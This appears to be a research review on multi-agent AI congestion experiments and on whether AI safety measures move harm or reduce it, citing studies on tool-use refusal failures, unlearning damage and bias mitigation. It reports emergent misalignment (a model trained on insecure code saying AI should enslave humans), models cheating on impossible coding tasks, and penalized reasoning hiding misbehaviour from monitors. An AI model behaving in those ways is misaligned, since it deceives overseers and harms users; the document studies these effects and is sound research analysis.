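When places are scarce, the comparison favours the coin-flippers. Johnson set their chance of requesting a place to capacity divided by population, so their requests match capacity on average, while the other agents never learned the capacity. When places are plentiful, the score favours the learners because it counts overload but ignores empty places. With five places, the coin-flippers request five on average and overload the system in about 36% of rounds. The agents that formed groups requested only three or four on average, so they avoided overload partly by leaving places unused.

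Johnson also reports that when there was only one place, some agents won 84% of rounds, although the system was overloaded 92% of the time. But under the rules, staying away from an overloaded resource counts as a win, so these agents may have won mostly by staying away.

In Mori and Johnson (2026), *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, groups of three or four agents competed for one or two places. Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. The rate for coin flips was 26% to 31% in the two set-ups for which the paper reports it. Mori and Johnson caution that other settings also differed between the runs. The models are also old now, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

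Scarcity can also lead agents to harm their own users later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that refilled over time. GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve while demand stayed within its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, it took them five to seven rounds to draw the reserve below the level at which it refills fastest, and they had less energy afterwards. Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because the researchers calculated that selfish users who gave enough weight to later rounds would have kept the reserve going.

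These results suggest that capability helps with what an agent can get right alone, such as completing a booking. Opus 5 teams beat Sonnet 5 teams in every row of the *Worse Together* table. But capability can hurt when better reasoning leads every agent to the same choice and there isn't room for all of them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both reasoned before choosing a server, and both crowded Server A.

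### The case against testing in a fixed world

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train and test AI on data that doesn't react to it, so the test conditions no longer hold once people, institutions and other AI systems respond to it after release. In one imagined case, rival booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations and the restaurants overbook in response, until fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

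They go on to argue that optimization in such a world can be self-undermining, meaning that a change that raises the test score lowers performance after release. The proof splits the effect of the change into two parts:

*change in real performance = direct gain + effect of other people's responses*

If the responses hurt the system and are strong enough, the total is negative. The algebra is right, but the result depends on assuming that the responses are harmful and large. In the road experiment, people's responses helped the agents. With 15 agents on one road, the agents' trips would have taken about 90 minutes if the five people had split evenly between the two roads. The trips took 80 minutes because nearly all the people moved to the other road.

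The agents' trouble also began before anyone had adapted to them, because copies of one model received the same message and made the same choice. This supports the more modest claim that a test in a fixed world can mislead. It also suggests that developers can catch some failures with little effort by testing many copies together. Trivedi and colleagues go further and want tests in which the other participants learn and respond. They acknowledge that such tests are hard to design, since the result depends on how the other participants learn and how far each tries to predict the rest.

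*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. Language models wrote strategies for three games, under either cooperative or selfish instructions, and 512 simulated users then tended to copy whichever set-ups earned more. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, groups of four ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best, and groups of 64 only 15%. Selfish instructions took over in the large groups in all three games. Here adaptation did make things worse, because users copied what worked for other users and ignored the harm to the group.

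That result is also relevant to the objection that competition will weed out uncooperative AI. Trivedi and colleagues reply that competition weeds them out only when participants meet repeatedly and can identify and punish those who cheat. The players in these games were anonymous, and cooperation survived best in small groups.

Another objection is that one well-aligned system would be safer than many competing ones. Their answer is that a single system still has to operate among people and institutions that respond to it, and leaves no backup if it fails. *Worse Together* partly supports the objection, since the coordinator usually did better, but the experiments didn't test what happens when a coordinator goes wrong. None of this evidence involves a superintelligence, so the claim in the title remains a prediction.

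### From games to real deployments

There is little evidence from real deployments. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' web crawlers, which competed to download training data and took some small code-hosting sites offline. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, cites field evidence that access to generative AI led to more uniform behaviour in the cryptocurrency market.

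The games leave out much of what prevents congestion in practice, such as queues, prices, usage limits and the random delays that engineers add before a program retries. The road experiment's prompts also told agents to think about how other drivers would react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another. The same prompt can also give different results on different days. Without the record of a successful request, GPT-6 Luna chose the recovered server 27% of the time in one batch and 52% in another. The games are therefore good evidence that these failures can happen and of what triggers them, but not of how common or large they will be.

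Suppose ten clinics each plan to use an agent that requests nurses from a shared pool. The hospital should test the agents with one, five and all ten clinics taking part, on days when the pool can meet demand and on days when it can't. It should give the agents the same messages they will get in use, because one sentence added half an hour to the average trip in the road experiment. It should compare the results with those from the present system without agents and from a simple rule that assigns nurses at random.

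The report should give waiting times for each clinic, with and without an agent, as well as the total. Ezaki and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the burden on each type of participant separately. The report should also count both idle nurses and refused requests. Realistic tests of this kind take a lot of time and computing. One pass through all the arrangements in *Worse Together* takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. A simple game with ten copies of the agent takes far less of both, and could show in advance whether the copies all ask for the same nurse.

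## Whether safety measures for AI models move harm or reduce it elsewhere

Developers make AI models safer by training them to behave well, adding instructions or making them forget dangerous knowledge. They then test the behaviour they wanted to change, but harm may also rise or fall in the behaviours, languages and tools that those tests leave out. In the best-controlled experiment so far, training a model to behave well in one area mostly improved its behaviour in others, an effect called diffusion of benefits. The clearest case of displacement is that making models forget dangerous knowledge also damages their harmless knowledge. Much of the other evidence shows only that models are less safe in some settings than in others.

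### What would show that a safety measure moved harm

A developer can keep a copy of a model from before a safety measure and compare its answers with the new version's on the same questions, which police can't do with a city they patrol. Because any further training can change a model's behaviour, the developer should also give another copy the same amount of ordinary training as a second control.

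Suppose safety training cuts the share of harmful requests that a model answers in ordinary chat from 20% to 5%. When the model uses tools, it still answers 12%. Whether the training moved harm into tool use depends on how the two control copies behave with tools:

| Original model | Copy with ordinary training | Safety-trained model | Effect of the safety training on tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
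| 12% | 12% | 12% | None |
| 18% | 18% | 12% | Less harm (diffusion of benefits) |
| 8% | 8% | 12% | More harm (displacement) |
| 8% | 12% | 12% | None, because ordinary training causes the same rise |

In every row, the final model is less safe with tools than in chat. The developer should close that gap, but the safety training moved harm only in the third row.

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests with pictures to 11 models that can read images. They tested each model with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in. Every model refused less often when it had tools. The share of requests that models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

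The content of the tool output seemed to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to almost the same failure rate as a real one. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6%, which suggests that the request has less influence on models as they process tool output.

Takehi and colleagues compared tool use with chat, not tool use before and after safety training, so their results don't show that the training made tool use more dangerous. GPT-5.4 might have answered most of the requests in both settings before its safety training. In that case, the training would have made tool use much safer, though not quite as safe as chat.

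### Narrow training with broad effects

Deciding which behaviours to check when evaluating a safety measure is difficult because training on one task can change behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for. When they asked the trained model questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. They call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

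Training on secure code in much the same way did not have this effect, so further training alone doesn't explain it. Training on the same flawed code also had no similar effect when the user had explicitly asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the comparison in four model families, each with an original model and versions trained on insecure and secure code by the same procedure. Alignment fell after insecure training in all four.

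The insecure-code result shows that a developer who tests only similar tasks can miss a large effect. It is not a case of displacement, because writing insecure code is not a safety measure. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage is also uneven, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this also works for safety training, developers could use it to choose which neighbouring questions to test instead of guessing from the topic.

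Good behaviour also spreads. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The control model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

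They compared the two models on 53 evaluations that others had built for different purposes. The model with the new data did better on 44 of them, and its average advantage was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three.

A stricter test used only health conversations for the 5% and then measured behaviour outside health. This model beat the control on 17 of 19 evaluations and was significantly worse on one. It scored 40.0% for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 13.6% for the control. It had seen no new coding data, so overlap between training and test can't easily explain the difference.

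This is the strongest evidence that a safety measure can have a diffusion of benefits. But it has the same weakness as the early counts of crime studies, because a tally of 44 to nine treats every evaluation as equally important. One of the three significant losses could matter more than several gains. A good result on one evaluation is also a poor substitute for running another, because across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between a model's ranks on two alignment evaluations was only about 0.11.

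A safety measure can also look more complete than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment, including further training on harmless data. The remedies reduced or eliminated misalignment on standard questions, but some remained when a question resembled the bad training data. Because they often reduced misalignment on those questions too, what remained was an unfixed part of the original problem rather than harm moved from elsewhere. Penalizing a model's visible reasoning may similarly stop it from writing about misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour.

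### Reducing one bias at a time

Work on social bias comes closer to testing for displacement, because researchers reduce one bias and then measure the others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models to answer questions about gender without bias, and tested them for bias on nine attributes before and after the training. In one question, parents must choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say which teacher is bad. The text sometimes contains the answer, but when it doesn't, the correct response is that nobody can tell.

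On questions whose answer could not be determined, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also fell for sexual orientation and disability. Overall accuracy does not show these losses. It rose for every attribute in all three models, which by itself would suggest a pure diffusion of benefits. Averaging over all attributes hides the losses even when only the undeterminable questions are counted, because that average rose by roughly three percentage points in each model.

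The same training seems to have helped most neighbours and harmed one. That harm may reflect models becoming more likely to name somebody, rather than more prejudiced, because half of the gender questions used in training had a clear answer. Naming either person in an unclear question counts as an error, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype. Paraschou and colleagues also did not train a copy of each model on unrelated questions for comparison, so the losses might have come from practice with this kind of test rather than from the content about gender.

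In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods for reducing bias to ten models. Each of the 160 experiments targeted bias about either race, religion, gender or profession. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments, and scores for the other three biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks.

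That looks as though harm moves more often than it falls, but the score combines bias with the ability to write sensible sentences:

*score = L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50*

*L* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. *S* is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is neutral. A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If a method lowers *S* to 56 but also lowers *L* to 80, the score falls to 70.4, even though the model has become less biased.

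Some of the 31.5% could therefore be general damage to the model. Methods aimed at bias about professions lowered the professions score by 3.16 points on average. As in crime research, harm can't have been displaced if the target didn't improve, and in about four-fifths of these experiments it didn't improve significantly. Religion had the largest good and bad spillovers, but the test had only 78 examples about religion, so a few changed answers could change the score a lot. The experiments are a good reason to check other biases after reducing one, but they are much weaker evidence that prejudice moves from one group to another.

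### Making a model forget

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage to related but harmless knowledge. They wrote harmless questions using keywords from the text that the model had to forget. If the text described mixing two dangerous substances, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a recipe. They removed any question that the forgotten text could help to answer, then compared the original and unlearned models' answers to the rest.

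In the main result, unlearned models gave extremely poor answers, typically incomplete or gibberish, to 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them. Earlier studies of the same unlearning methods had found little damage on standard tests of general knowledge.

The unlearning worked on its target. With three of the four methods, the researchers continued until the model gave no harmful answers on the set it had to forget. But the model then performed worse than the original on harmless knowledge related to the target, which is displacement as defined here.

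Ko and colleagues report an even higher failure rate of 98.7% for questions on more distant topics. However, they trained a second AI model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept those that got the worst answers. Their result shows that damage exists far from the target, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into it.

A smaller problem is that counting only questions the original model answered well can find losses but never gains, and some answers get worse by chance whenever a model changes. The bias study by Paraschou and colleagues was fairer on this point, because its statistical test compared the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea of knowledge holes to models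 that read images, and it also counts only failures on questions the original model got right.

Repairing the damage proved difficult. When Ko and colleagues taught the lost knowledge back to the model, they had to balance better answers to harmless questions against the return of harmful answers. New gaps in its knowledge also appeared as they closed the old ones. A developer might do better to predict the damage before unlearning, and *PreUnlearn* (2026) examines which sets of text are likely to cause it.

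The net effect of a safety measure could still be good. Suppose it makes a model fail on one in every thousand ordinary questions. A model that answers a million such questions a day would then fail a thousand users. Most of them would lose a few minutes, and a developer could reasonably accept that to keep one person from building a weapon. But if that person could easily find the instructions elsewhere, the measure would prevent very little harm.

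### One safety instruction in sixteen languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) makes the bolder claim that a safety measure can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. In each, ten AI agents lived in an imagined residential facility where the pressure on them to accept coercion grew over 15 turns. Fukui instructed none, some or all of the agents to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui did not retrain the models, so the results apply to a prompt rather than to safety training.

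Fukui measured each group with an index of "collective pathology". The index combines three frequencies, which a program first puts on a common scale. It adds how often agents expressed private thoughts, which the program recognised by brackets or asterisks, to how often they used sexual words, then subtracts how often they used protective words.

The first study used 150 simulations with Llama 3.3 70B. When all ten agents had the instruction, the index was 1.84 standard deviations lower in English and 0.77 standard deviations higher in Japanese than when none had it. If that result holds, a developer who tested the instruction only in English and then used it everywhere would move harm into Japanese without noticing.

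The Japanese result is tentative, however. With 15 simulations in each condition, the 95% interval ran from 0.06 to 1.92. The study was exploratory, and Fukui had not predicted a reversal. The reversal also appeared in only one of the three models tested. In GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, the index fell slightly in Japanese, though not significantly. In English, it fell in all three models, significantly in two.

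Fukui also acknowledges a simpler explanation. The instruction was in English even when the agents spoke Japanese, so the trouble might come from following an instruction in another language rather than from conversing in Japanese. Repeating the experiment with a Japanese instruction would help separate the two.

Across all 16 languages, the index rose in eight and fell in eight. In the eight where it rose, which include French, Dutch, Chinese and Arabic, the overall trend with saturation was not statistically significant. The difference between the two sets of languages came from private thoughts alone, since sexual and protective words changed by similar amounts in both. Fukui interprets private thoughts as withdrawal from the group, but they may only show that an agent is considering a coercive order.

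A second index, for "dissociation", rose with saturation in 15 of the 16 languages. Fukui takes this as a hidden cost that appears even where the first index improves. The two formulas give a reason for doubt:

*pathology = private thoughts + sexual words − protective words*

*dissociation = private thoughts + protective words − sexual words*

If the instruction leaves agents' private thoughts unchanged, the dissociation index rises by one point for every point the pathology index falls. The dissociation index counts it as harm when agents use more protective words and fewer sexual ones, even though the instruction asked them to do this. A rise in that index alone therefore can't show that harm moved somewhere less visible.

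A more direct measure would be whether anyone in the group stopped the coercion. Fukui reports some evidence of this kind. About 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese were general appeals to harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often defended a particular person. The Japanese share was the same with and without the instruction, so the instruction did not cause it. The gap between languages is a good reason to test a safety measure in every language where people will use it.

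### Misuse that moves to another model

The discussion so far has covered the effects of safety measures on other behaviours of the same model. But when a company blocks someone from misusing its model, that person may turn to a less guarded one. This is the closest AI equivalent of the displacement that criminologists study, because a person with a motive chooses which model to use.

Developers' threat reports describe misuse that companies have found and stopped. They can show that people misuse a model and that the company acted, but a company sees only its own service. After it closes an account, the misuse disappears from its records whether the person gave up or went elsewhere.

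Suppose a company shuts down 100 equally harmful fraud schemes that use its AI model. If 60 of them move to a less capable model and do half as much damage there, 30% of the original harm remains, a net reduction of 70%. If all 100 move and do as much damage as before, harm doesn't fall at all. The company would report 100 closed schemes in both cases.

To show that blocking fraudsters from one company's model displaces them to another's, researchers would need to find that their use of the second model rose after the block, and by more than it rose among similar fraudsters who weren't blocked. Evidence that a fraudster used both models isn't enough, because the fraudster may have used both all along. Several companies would have to pool their records to make the comparison, and those records would still omit anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately.

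By analogy with crime, people who make a living from fraud should be more likely to switch to another model when blocked than someone who asked a harmful question out of curiosity, especially where a capable model without safeguards is easy to get. A block could also reduce harm on other services if companies warn one another and close the same person's accounts there.

Outcomes outside the AI companies would be better evidence than account closures, because a bank records a fraud whichever model helped write the message. If a company introduces a safeguard in different countries on different dates for practical reasons, researchers could check whether fraud losses fell first where the safeguard came first. They would need to choose a type of fraud that depends heavily on AI, or the effect would be too small to detect.

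### The claim that regulation displaces harm

Governments can also move harm from one place to another. Paz, discussed in the first section, calls displacement a "predictable failure mode" of regulation by risk category, because companies adapt. They may move work to places or partners that the rules don't cover, or redesign products to fit a lower category without making them safer.

Paz supports this with an imagined case in which a regulator requires bias audits for AI systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Companies then divide each decision among several smaller systems, each of which passes its audit even though the combination still discriminates. Small companies leave the market because they can't afford to comply. Paz says people have observed this pattern repeatedly, but offers no measurements of discrimination before and after any real regulation.

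The mechanism is plausible and gives reason to expect some displacement, but not to expect that displacement cancels the benefit. Paz also correctly points out that a lack of visible violations does not prove a lack of harm. But it can't count as evidence that harm has moved either, because then no result could disprove the theory.

Paz recommends that governments treat new rules as provisional, simulate their effects and monitor the whole system, and does not conclude that regulation is futile. Such monitoring could test the claim directly. For the hiring rules, researchers could send matched fictional applications to employers before and after the rules take effect, and compare the change in discrimination with the change at similar employers in a country without the rules. This would measure the final decision, however many systems contributed to it. The study would also have to include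 employers exempt from the rules, because discrimination should rise there if the theory is correct.
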